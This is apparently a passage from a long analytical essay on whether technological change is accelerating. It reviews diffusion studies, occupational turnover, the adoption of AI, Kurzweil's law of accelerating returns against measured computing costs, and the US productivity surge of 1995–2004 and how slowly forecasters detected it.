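*Future Shock* (1971), a short note filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, was an immediate challenge to the premise of Toffler's book. It distinguishes technological change from change in how people live. For example, a nuclear power station is a major advance, but the light switch at home works as it always did. Electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio all came into common use between 1890 and 1930, and the note argues that technology changed daily life much more slowly in the thirty years before 1971. It attributes the stresses of the late 1960s to rapid social and political change. The note too relies on a list compiled from memory, without any measurement, but it shows that a well-informed observer in Toffler's time could see a slowdown in the same decades.

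### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Economists have since assembled much better data, which show that Toffler was right about the direction of change. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

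Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and separated two things that Toffler had run together: when a technology arrives in a country, and how much people there end up using it. Records of the first spindle or telephone in each country are patchy, so they inferred both from the shape of the curve that usage follows. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the curve is

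$$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D),$$

where $y$ is the logarithm of the amount in use, $t$ the year, $\tau$ the year of invention and $D$ the adoption lag. Usage climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then settles onto a straighter path. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down. About a third of the estimates were implausible or too imprecise, often because the data began after the steep part was over, and Comin and Mestieri dropped them.

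In Western countries, the lag fell by about 0.8% for each year later that a technology was invented, and elsewhere by about 1.1%. At the Western rate, it halves about every 90 years. Lynn's figures imply a halving about every 40 years, though he measured the time to a first commercial product, not the time to arrival in each country. Shrinking by a steady percentage is steady exponential growth in reverse, so the lag keeps getting shorter without a sudden collapse.

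Although new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner, countries outside the West used a typical technology about half as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. In 1820 average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the late arrival of technologies explains much of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

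Some evidence points the other way. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' usage converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added six recent technologies and found signs of a real break. Some of their estimates are below, with use expressed relative to the average for advanced economies.

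| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

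Fink and colleagues found that lags fell by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented later. The gap in use also began to close for the later technologies. If these findings held up, Toffler would have been right about acceleration, but a few decades early.

But the later group consists of three generations of mobile network: 2G, 3G and 4G. The study dates each from its first commercial launch but dates solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, so the mobile lags leave out the years between idea and product. Each generation was also partly an upgrade of the one before it, run by companies that already had masts and customers. And the "use" of 4G counts everyone living within reach of a network, even people without a phone that can connect to it. Technologies that need new factories and infrastructure have arrived much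 more slowly. Solar power took longer than the telephone, and the average lag for electric cars was only two years shorter than for ordinary cars. The record supports a long, fairly steady decline in lags, with much quicker arrival for digital products that run on existing equipment.

### Turnover between occupations

If technology had been upending work faster and faster, as both the memorandum and *Future Shock* implied, the mix of occupations should also have been changing faster. In *False Alarmism*, Robert Atkinson and John Wu (2017) used census records to add up the jobs gained in growing occupations and the jobs lost in shrinking ones, decade by decade from 1850 to 2015. They divided each total by employment at the start of the decade. This turnover exceeded 50% between 1850 and 1870. From 2000 to 2015 it was around 10%, the lowest in the series.

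In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured turnover by adding up the sizes of the changes in each occupation's share of employment. If one occupation shrinks from 10% of all jobs to 7% and another grows from 5% to 8%, the two add six percentage points to the total. Deming and his colleagues too found that change had slowed. Turnover was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Personal computers and the internet arrived in those years, and many people felt that work was changing faster than ever.

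The main reason is that the earlier changes were so large. Around 1900 more than a third of American workers were in farming, and no occupation today is big enough for a decline on that scale. These series rule out the idea that technology has been pushing people out of their occupations at an accelerating rate since the 1960s. They don't show that working life has become stable, because they miss change within an occupation. A secretary in 1960 and one in 2010 are counted as having the same job, though they did quite different work.

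Deming, Ong and Summers also saw signs of a recent pick-up. The share of jobs in science, engineering and computing had grown by more than half since 2010, employment in retail sales had fallen by a quarter in ten years, and growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled. Most of this happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and online shopping is a more likely cause of the retail losses than generative AI. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (2025) compared the years since ChatGPT's release with the early years of the internet. They found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster this time, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

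### How quickly AI is spreading

AI has spread between countries with hardly any lag. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI services at launch and only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users. No other technology in their data reached so many countries so fast, though a chatbot needs only a browser, and people already had phones and computers.

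National surveys of American adults by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming provide the most direct comparison with earlier technologies. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, about 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. About 20% of people used a personal computer three years after the first IBM PC, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. On these figures, AI is spreading about twice as fast as the internet did and nearly three times as fast as the PC did.

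The size of that lead depends on the year from which each technology is counted. Bick and his coauthors count the PC from 1981 and the internet from 1995, when each became a mass-market product, and they count AI from ChatGPT for the same reason. Comin and Mestieri date the PC from 1973 and the internet from 1983. If AI were dated from the first large language models, its curve would look less steep as well. But AI would probably keep some of its lead under any consistent rule, partly because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a basic chatbot is free.

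More than half of adults had taken up generative AI within three years, faster than anything in Toffler's examples. But in the same 2025 surveys, workers spent only about 6% of their total working hours using it.

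## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Alvin Toffler's evidence for a general speeding-up covered about a century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to see the same pattern back to the origin of life. He argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to make the next, so each stage arrives sooner. The first cells took billions of years, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and fire and the wheel tens of thousands. By 2001, in his view, a fundamental change of method took only a few years.

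Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace, with the pace doubling every decade. This total uses each decade's final pace for the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. But a pace that doubles every ten years grows by a steady 7% a year. Henry Adams found the same rate in coal output and also called it acceleration.

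Kurzweil's stronger claim was that the doubling times were shrinking. For his main example, computing, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extended the argument and predicted the "singularity", a change too fast for unaided humans to follow, for 2045.

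### Why the doubling times should shrink

Kurzweil supported the computing claim with a small model. Let $V$ be the computing power a dollar buys, $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $N$ the amount people spend on computing. Better knowledge makes better computers, and computers help people add to the knowledge:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that knowledge grows at the rate $c_1 c_2 N$. If spending is constant, that rate is constant too, and computing improves exponentially. If spending grows by a steady percentage, the growth rate of computing rises with it. Kurzweil called the result "double" exponential growth. Unlike the population formula of 1960, this growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, and Kurzweil said his singularity would only *look* like a break to people living through it.

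All of the acceleration in the model therefore comes from rising spending, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, though chipmakers have needed ever more research to keep improving their chips.

The curve Kurzweil fitted to his machines gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $t$:

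$$C(t) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(t-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}.$$

Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Unlike his most famous chart, this is a forecast that later measurements can contradict.

### The milestone chart

That chart, in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the events as running from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. They lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between them shrink towards nothing as the line nears the present.

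A line like this can appear even if history never speeds up. Suppose notable events happen at a steady rate of $r$ a year, and that the chance of a compiler listing an event falls in proportion to its age $a$, so that the chance is $k/a$. Around age $a$, the list then contains $rk/a$ events per year of history, and the average gap between them is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a}{rk}, \qquad \log(\text{gap}) = \log a - \log(rk).$$

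On two logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1. (If the chance falls with some other power of age, the line is still straight but has a different slope.)

The line also ends at whatever date the compiler draws it. Someone in 2000 might remember one great event from about ten years earlier, one from a hundred, one from a thousand and one from ten thousand. Those events would date from about 8000 BC, AD 1000, 1900 and 1990. The gaps between them are about 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and if they kept shrinking tenfold, they would shrink to zero in 2000. Someone with the same habits in 1900 would have listed events from about 8100 BC, AD 900, 1800 and 1890, and concluded that the gaps would reach zero in 1900.

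This kind of bias is likely because records disappear and people lump old changes together. For example, people usually count the spread of farming, which took thousands of years, as one event, but the personal computer and the World Wide Web as two.

When critics accused Kurzweil of choosing events to fit the line, he replied with 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, whose events scattered around much the same line. This is a fair answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't address the bias derived above, because all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date, with the same records. Their agreement shows only that educated people in the late twentieth century had similar ideas about which events mattered.

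The bias can't explain all of the apparent acceleration, because technology surely changed more slowly in the Stone Age than in the twentieth century. But the chart would be straight with or without acceleration, so it isn't evidence that the pace was still rising when Kurzweil drew it.

### Modis's forecasts

One way around the problem is to fix a list of milestones, extrapolate from it, and wait to see whether the forecast holds. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis did more or less this. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered thirteen lists of milestones, which Kurzweil later drew on for his book. Modis treated all the milestones as equally important and, as *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains, defined the complexity of each as its importance divided by the time until the next. Halving the gap therefore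 doubles the complexity, and any bias in the gaps also biases the measure.

Modis then fitted two curves. An exponential implied that milestones would keep coming faster, while an S-shaped logistic curve implied that the rate of change had peaked and would soon fall. The first half of an S-curve looks much like the approach to a singularity, so the data were consistent with both curves. Modis chose the S-curve, partly because it fitted better and partly on common sense. In later essays he rejected the singularity, arguing that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve.

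Twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next one at around 2033. The result seems to support the S-curve, but it depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could nominate the smartphone or deep learning, and Modis himself soon added AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) ranks AI as comparable in importance to the internet and expects the next milestone in about 2050–2052. On that count, the milestone due in 2033 came most of a decade early. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still expects the pace to slow soon.

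### Computing power per dollar

Speed and price are easier to measure than importance. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1 and linked a chain of tests to it, from addition times for early machines to modern benchmarks for later ones. Errors could easily build up over such a long chain, so he checked the result by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times faster than a person by this direct test and 410 billion times faster by the chained index.

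The table compares his results and some newer ones with Kurzweil's formula. Each figure is the number of years computing power per dollar took to double, and the formula's value is for roughly the middle of each period.

| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | All devices (Nordhaus) | No clear improvement | 3–4 |
| 1945–1955 | All devices | 1.5 | 2.2 |
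| 1955–1965 | All devices | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | All devices | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | All devices | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | All devices | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | All devices | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics chips | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics chips | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Kurzweil was right that computing in 2001 was improving much faster than it had a century earlier, and right that power per dollar was then doubling about every year. But Nordhaus's figures don't show a smooth acceleration. They show a break at around 1944, when electronics replaced mechanical parts, then forty years in which progress if anything slowed, and a second break in the mid-1980s. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 averages a long slow period with the first few years of electronic computers. (Nordhaus warns that his own figures from before 1945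 may contain large errors.)

Other measures of information technology also grew faster than exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, each with and without adjusting for cost, using only machines that set a record in their day. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. Exponential growth at a constant rate failed the statistical tests in all six.

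They then tried three curves that allow acceleration: a hyperbola, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. After a penalty for extra parameters, the broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best. The three curves almost coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterward, so one could accept that computing *had* accelerated without knowing whether it would continue to accelerate.

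### The slowdown after 2005

The acceleration did not continue, at least for ordinary processors. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, because smaller transistors needed less power. When that stopped, running chips faster made them hotter, and clock speeds stalled. Chipmakers instead put several processors on one chip, which speeds up only work that can run in parallel.

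*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. Its results, converted from base-ten logarithms, show that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade and 3% a year after 2015. On one of the four benchmarks, costs rose after 2015. Without that benchmark, the fall after 2015 is about 9% a year, still slower than in either earlier period.

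Kurzweil answered this sort of evidence by arguing that each technology follows its own S-curve, and that when one levels off another takes over. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, to end by 2019. He thought the successor would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) took over, rather than nanotubes. They were designed to draw images for games, and they do many similar calculations at once, as neural networks require. How much they sustained the overall trend depends on their share of the world's computing. Coyle and Hampton calculated that if that share had reached half by 2022, computing costs fell almost as fast after 2015 as in the decade before. If it was 5%, the fall slowed to about 4% a year. They date the slowdown for computing as a whole to the mid-2010s,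 or to 2010 in the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*.

But GPUs have not restored the pace of the 1990s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. The chips' speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.3 years, close to the pace of desktop processors in the late 1990s. But their price rose by 23% a year, so speed per dollar doubled only about every 2.2 years.

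The rate of improvement also depends on what is measured. On the same chips, memory per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, and speed at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need has fallen since 2022, as Nvidia gave the chip space to AI. A popular claim that GPU performance doubles every 1.08 years, known as Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, partly reflects a switch to shorter, less precise numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the claimed growth rate at nearly double their own.

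Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* corrects for the length of the numbers and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years on average between 2023 and 2025, but it barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Anyone who started measuring in mid-2024 would have seen a sharp acceleration. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, while Kurzweil's formula gives nearly 800 times for those nine years.

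Supercomputers kept up with his schedule for longer. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list went from 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, which Nordhaus calculates as growth of 87% a year. That pace held until about 2013. From then until November 2024, when El Capitan in California topped the list with 1.74 billion billion operations a second, the record doubled only about every two years. These machines also became far more expensive, so their growth in speed is a poor measure of how much more computing a dollar buys.

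Progress in computing thus accelerated over the twentieth century as a whole, most clearly in two bursts, but after about 2005 the doubling time returned to roughly two years. That is still very fast by the standards of almost any other industry, but it contradicts the law's prediction that progress would keep accelerating.

### The dated predictions

To get dates from his curve, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to match this by 2010. The fastest supercomputer in November 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed, and the fastest machine passed it in 2013, a small miss for such a forecast.

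Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the same power by around 2023, which was much too early. At the average price that Epoch AI reports for early 2023, $1,000 bought about 70,000 billion 8-bit operations a second. His figure was almost 300 times higher, and at the end of 2025 it was still about 115 times higher than what $1,000 could buy. Gaming chips are cheaper per operation, and inflation has nearly doubled prices since 2001, but neither comes close to explaining the gap. If the operations per second that a dollar buys on AI chips double every 1.7 years, they would reach his figure in the late 2030s.

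Most of his predictions concerned products and habits, which are harder to score. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 43% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had scored himself on 147 predictions and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. One failed prediction was that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer.

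Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the book's 2019 predictions, using 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements. More than half of their ratings judged the statements plainly false. This drop in accuracy is expected from the computing data, because a forecaster who overestimates acceleration should do worse the further ahead he looks. It only weakly confirms that explanation, though, because twenty-year forecasts are harder for everyone and Armstrong had no rival forecaster's list to compare. Many of the failed predictions were also about how quickly people would adopt technologies, which no formula for chips could predict.

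Kurzweil's dates for AI have been more accurate than his dates for hardware. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, which was a few years too early. But he also expected robots the size of blood cells to be ready to scan the brain from inside by 2030, and no such robots are close to ready.

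*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". He also expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, in that year. That date now looks late for short conversations, since AI systems were already fooling many people by the mid-2020s. Many researchers found 2029 fanciful for intellectual work in general when he proposed it. It now looks plausible for that work, though still early for everything people do, including plumbing and nursing.

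Sceptics who dismissed the date were therefore more wrong than Kurzweil. But his success with the date doesn't show that the law is right, because AI did not arrive by the route he described. He thought copying the brain's design from detailed scans was the most promising way to get the software, and he expected the hardware to become cheap enough for anyone to own. Developers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, in data centres costing billions of dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needs of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, several times faster than chips get cheaper. Developers have made up most of the difference by buying more chips.

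## The rise in US productivity growth, 1995 to 2004

In the mid-1980s, computing power per dollar began to double about every year, but US output per hour kept growing as slowly as it had since 1973. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the usual explanations, starting with the simplest, that computers were not really everywhere because they made up only a small share of the US capital stock.

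Current Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that US output per hour outside farming grew roughly 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and 1.5% a year again from 2004 to 2019. The faster years left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the old rate, and the gain lasted. From 2019, this looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity spread over nine years, but in 2000 many people thought it was the start of a "New Economy" with permanently faster growth.

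### Greenspan's case against the statistics

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, believed that productivity growth was accelerating before the official figures showed it. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces his argument through the transcripts of the Fed committee that sets interest rates. In December 1995, Greenspan told the committee that firms were reorganising around new equipment and software, and that the gains were hard to find mainly because "the data are lousy".

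He reasoned from the identity that growth in labour cost per unit of output equals growth in hourly pay minus growth in output per hour. Pay and profits were rising, but prices were not rising much, so output per hour was probably growing faster than the statistics showed. In 1996 he had two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, look into it. They found no acceleration in the data, but they also found that, on the official figures, productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which was hard to believe.

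He was right that the statistics were too low. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that the estimate of annual productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 rose from 0.89% in September 1996 to 1.40% in February 2000, and is now 1.51%. But those years came before the acceleration. A large revision of the national accounts in 1999 counted software as investment for the first time. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that the revision's changes of method added 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth from 1987 to 1994, but only 0.2 from 1995 to 1998. Those changes raised measured growth in both periods and made the acceleration slightly smaller.

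Greenspan's view helped him argue for holding off on interest-rate rises, but mismeasurement alone was a poor reason to wait. The American Prospect points out that if the statistics understated productivity, they also understated output, so the economy was no further below its limits than everyone thought. Greenspan's argument required productivity growth to be speeding up, so that those limits were rising faster.

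Alan Greenspan's record of recognizing faster productivity growth is mixed. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was real. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, productivity grew 0.2% that year and 0.7% the next. Ten years earlier his predecessor, Paul Volcker, had called the staff's productivity estimates pessimistic, and in 1984 Volcker and a colleague took a boom in electronic equipment as a sign of gains to come. The staff held to a trend of about 1.25%, and growth over the 1980s averaged 1.4%. By December 1995, optimism based on equipment orders and managers' stories had already been wrong twice, so the staff had a decent reason to doubt it the third time, even though it turned out to be right.

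### Where the extra growth came from

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, gave the best-known breakdown of the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used growth accounting, a method that Solow had pioneered in 1957. It splits growth in output per hour into parts:

$$g_{Y/L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_{K_i/L} + \alpha_L\, g_q + m.$$

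Here $g_{K_i/L}$ is the growth of each kind of capital per hour worked, $g_q$ is the growth in the skills of the workforce, and each $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to that input. The last term, $m$, is multifactor productivity, the growth left after the other terms are subtracted. It includes the effects of better technology and organisation, and any errors in the data.

Nobody can observe the income share of computers directly, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that firms buy each kind of equipment until it earns the same net return as any other. In 1997 that return was about 4%. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value a year to depreciation and another 34% because new computers kept getting cheaper, so it had to bring in 68% of its value a year to be worth buying.

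They used the same arithmetic to answer Solow. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year but earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth (17% × 1.4%). After 1995 the stock grew 36% a year and its share of income rose to 1.8%, which more than doubled the contribution. The table gives their full breakdown of growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year.

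| Source of growth | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology per hour worked | 0.48 | 0.94 | +0.46 |
| Other capital per hour worked | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
| Skills of the workforce | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Multifactor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | +0.26 |
| Multifactor productivity elsewhere | 0.36 | 0.78 | +0.43 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 1.61 | 2.66 | +1.05 |

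Using information technology and making computers together account for about two thirds of the acceleration. The internet got most of the attention but contributed little at that point. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%. The savings came to $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, which added well under 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

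The two-thirds figure depends on the assumption about returns. If firms were buying computers that never paid off, as some surely were during the dot-com boom, computers contributed less and something else contributed more. Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware alone contributed 0.6 percentage points a year. Other economists' estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.82, except for one that was negative. The acceleration has held up well through later data revisions. On FRED's current figures, productivity growth was 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 2.8% from 1995 to 1999.

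### Gordon's objections

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University found a much smaller improvement over the same years. He argued that part of the gain was temporary, because output per hour rises in a boom. According to Gordon (2000), *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*, hours worked change by only about three quarters as much as output, so an economy growing two points faster than it can sustain will show about half a point of productivity growth that won't last. He attributed 0.54 points of the 2.82% annual productivity growth from late 1995 to late 1999 to the boom. That left a trend of 2.28%, which was 0.81 points above the trend from 1972 to 1995.

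He also found that the gains were concentrated in durable manufacturing, which includes computers and produced about 12% of output. In the other 88% of the economy, trend productivity growth had risen by 0.24 percentage points, and nearly all of that rise disappeared when he adjusted for changes in price measurement and workforce skills. Most of the country's computers were in that 88%, so he thought the Solow paradox still held there.

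The 2001 recession was a good test of the first objection. If the boom had caused the gains, they should have faded when it ended. But output per hour grew about 2% in 2001 and more than 4% in each of the next two years, according to the figures available in early 2004. Gordon raised his estimate of the trend from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. His second objection weakened too. In 1999 he had attributed the whole rise in the trend to computer manufacturing, but Oliner and Sichel showed that this no longer followed when he applied his own method to the revised national accounts. By 2002 the economist Kevin Stiroh had also found gains in industries that used the technology but did not produce it.

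But Gordon had also argued that the greatest benefits of computers already lay in the past. He reasoned that computing power was growing exponentially while people's time was fixed, and that much of the internet replaced things people already did, such as watching television or ordering from catalogues. He was wrong about the next few years, but his view looks much more accurate for the fifteen years after 2004. His estimate of trend productivity growth was highest just before growth slowed.

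### How long the break took to detect

The acceleration was hard to judge at the time because the series was noisy and its figures were revised. The table gives percentage growth in output per hour for four years, as it appeared on different dates. Edge and colleagues collected the earlier figures, and the last column comes from FRED's series, which covers almost the same part of the economy.

| Year | First January after the year ended | January 2000 | January 2004 | Current |
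|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The data available in January 1997 showed productivity growth slowing. Later revisions could lower growth estimates as well as raise them. The estimate for 2000 was initially 4.4%, but by 2004 it had been revised to 2.8%.

Forecasters reacted slowly. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the average estimate of long-run productivity growth was 1.6% in early 1995, 1.4% in 1997 and 1.7% in 1999, before it jumped to 2.4% in 2000. The 1970s had gone much the same way in reverse, with the president's economic advisers taking until 1979 to cut their estimate from 2.8% to 1.5%. Edge and colleagues found that a one-line rule reproduces this behaviour closely:

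$$\hat g_t = \hat g_{t-1} + 0.115\,(g_t - \hat g_{t-1}).$$

Each year, forecasters in effect moved their estimate of the trend, $\hat g$, by 11.5% of the gap between it and the latest growth figure, $g_t$. Suppose the true trend jumps from 1.5% to 3% and growth is exactly 3% every year afterward. After $n$ years a fraction $0.885^n$ of the gap remains, so the estimate takes almost six years to close half the gap. After nine years it reaches 2.5%. The actual survey average was 2.6% in early 2004, nine years after the acceleration began and when the fast growth was nearly over.

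A forecaster who reacts faster than this also reacts to more noise, because the usual year-to-year swings in productivity growth are about as large as the breaks in its trend. Edge and colleagues tried a rule with nearly double the step. It put trend growth at 0.8% in 1997, just before growth took off, and at 3.2% in 2004, just before growth slumped. Quarterly figures are even noisier. They have fallen below zero or exceeded 5% at an annual rate in 43% of quarters since 1947, so a single good quarter, such as the 3.6% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the third quarter of 2026, is very weak evidence of a change in trend.

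James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to estimate the productivity trend better by adding data on pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked. In theory, both should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but with different noise. Their model assumes that the trend is always growing at either 2.9% or 1.3%, and it estimates the probability of each. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), they ran the model on the data as it stood in each past year. The probability of the faster rate rose distinctly in 1998 and was close to 100% in 1999, within about two years of the break in the trend.

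That would have been a clear improvement on the forecasters. But Kahn and Rich built the model after the break had become obvious, and it is much easier to design a detector for a known event, so the next break was a fairer test.

### Extrapolating after 2004

In mid-2005 the model began to signal a possible return to slow productivity growth because pay growth was weak. The signal disappeared when the government revised the pay figures upwards. In the November 2006 article, Kahn and Rich called the signal a "false alarm", put the probability of slow growth below 5% and forecast productivity growth of nearly 3% a year for the coming decade.

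The alarm had been correct, according to *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011). After another revision in the summer of 2007, the model dated a slowdown to 2004. Its results became less clear in 2009, when output per hour appeared to surge by more than 6%. In August 2011 another revision raised the probability of slow growth from about 0.4 to 0.9. By then, growth since 2004 had averaged 1.65% a year, compared with 3.2% over the previous eight years. The model was supposed to detect such a change within two years, but it took seven, and its conclusion changed twice in that time.

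Other forecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake. In early 2004 the Congressional Budget Office expected long-run growth of 2.2%, the president's economic advisers 2.1% and the professional forecasters 2.6%. All three forecasts were too high, and those that had moved least towards the new rate came closest. Small differences in annual growth compound over time. Output per hour grows by a third in ten years at 2.9% a year, but by about a sixth at 1.5%.

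A likely cause of the slowdown is that firms had used up the one-off gains from reorganising around networked computers. Progress in ordinary processors also slowed from about 2005, and in Oliner and Sichel's accounting, slower price falls for computers reduce both terms that had driven the acceleration. It's still uncertain how much each mattered. The financial crisis of 2008 can't have started the slowdown, which began several years earlier.

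### The productivity J-curve

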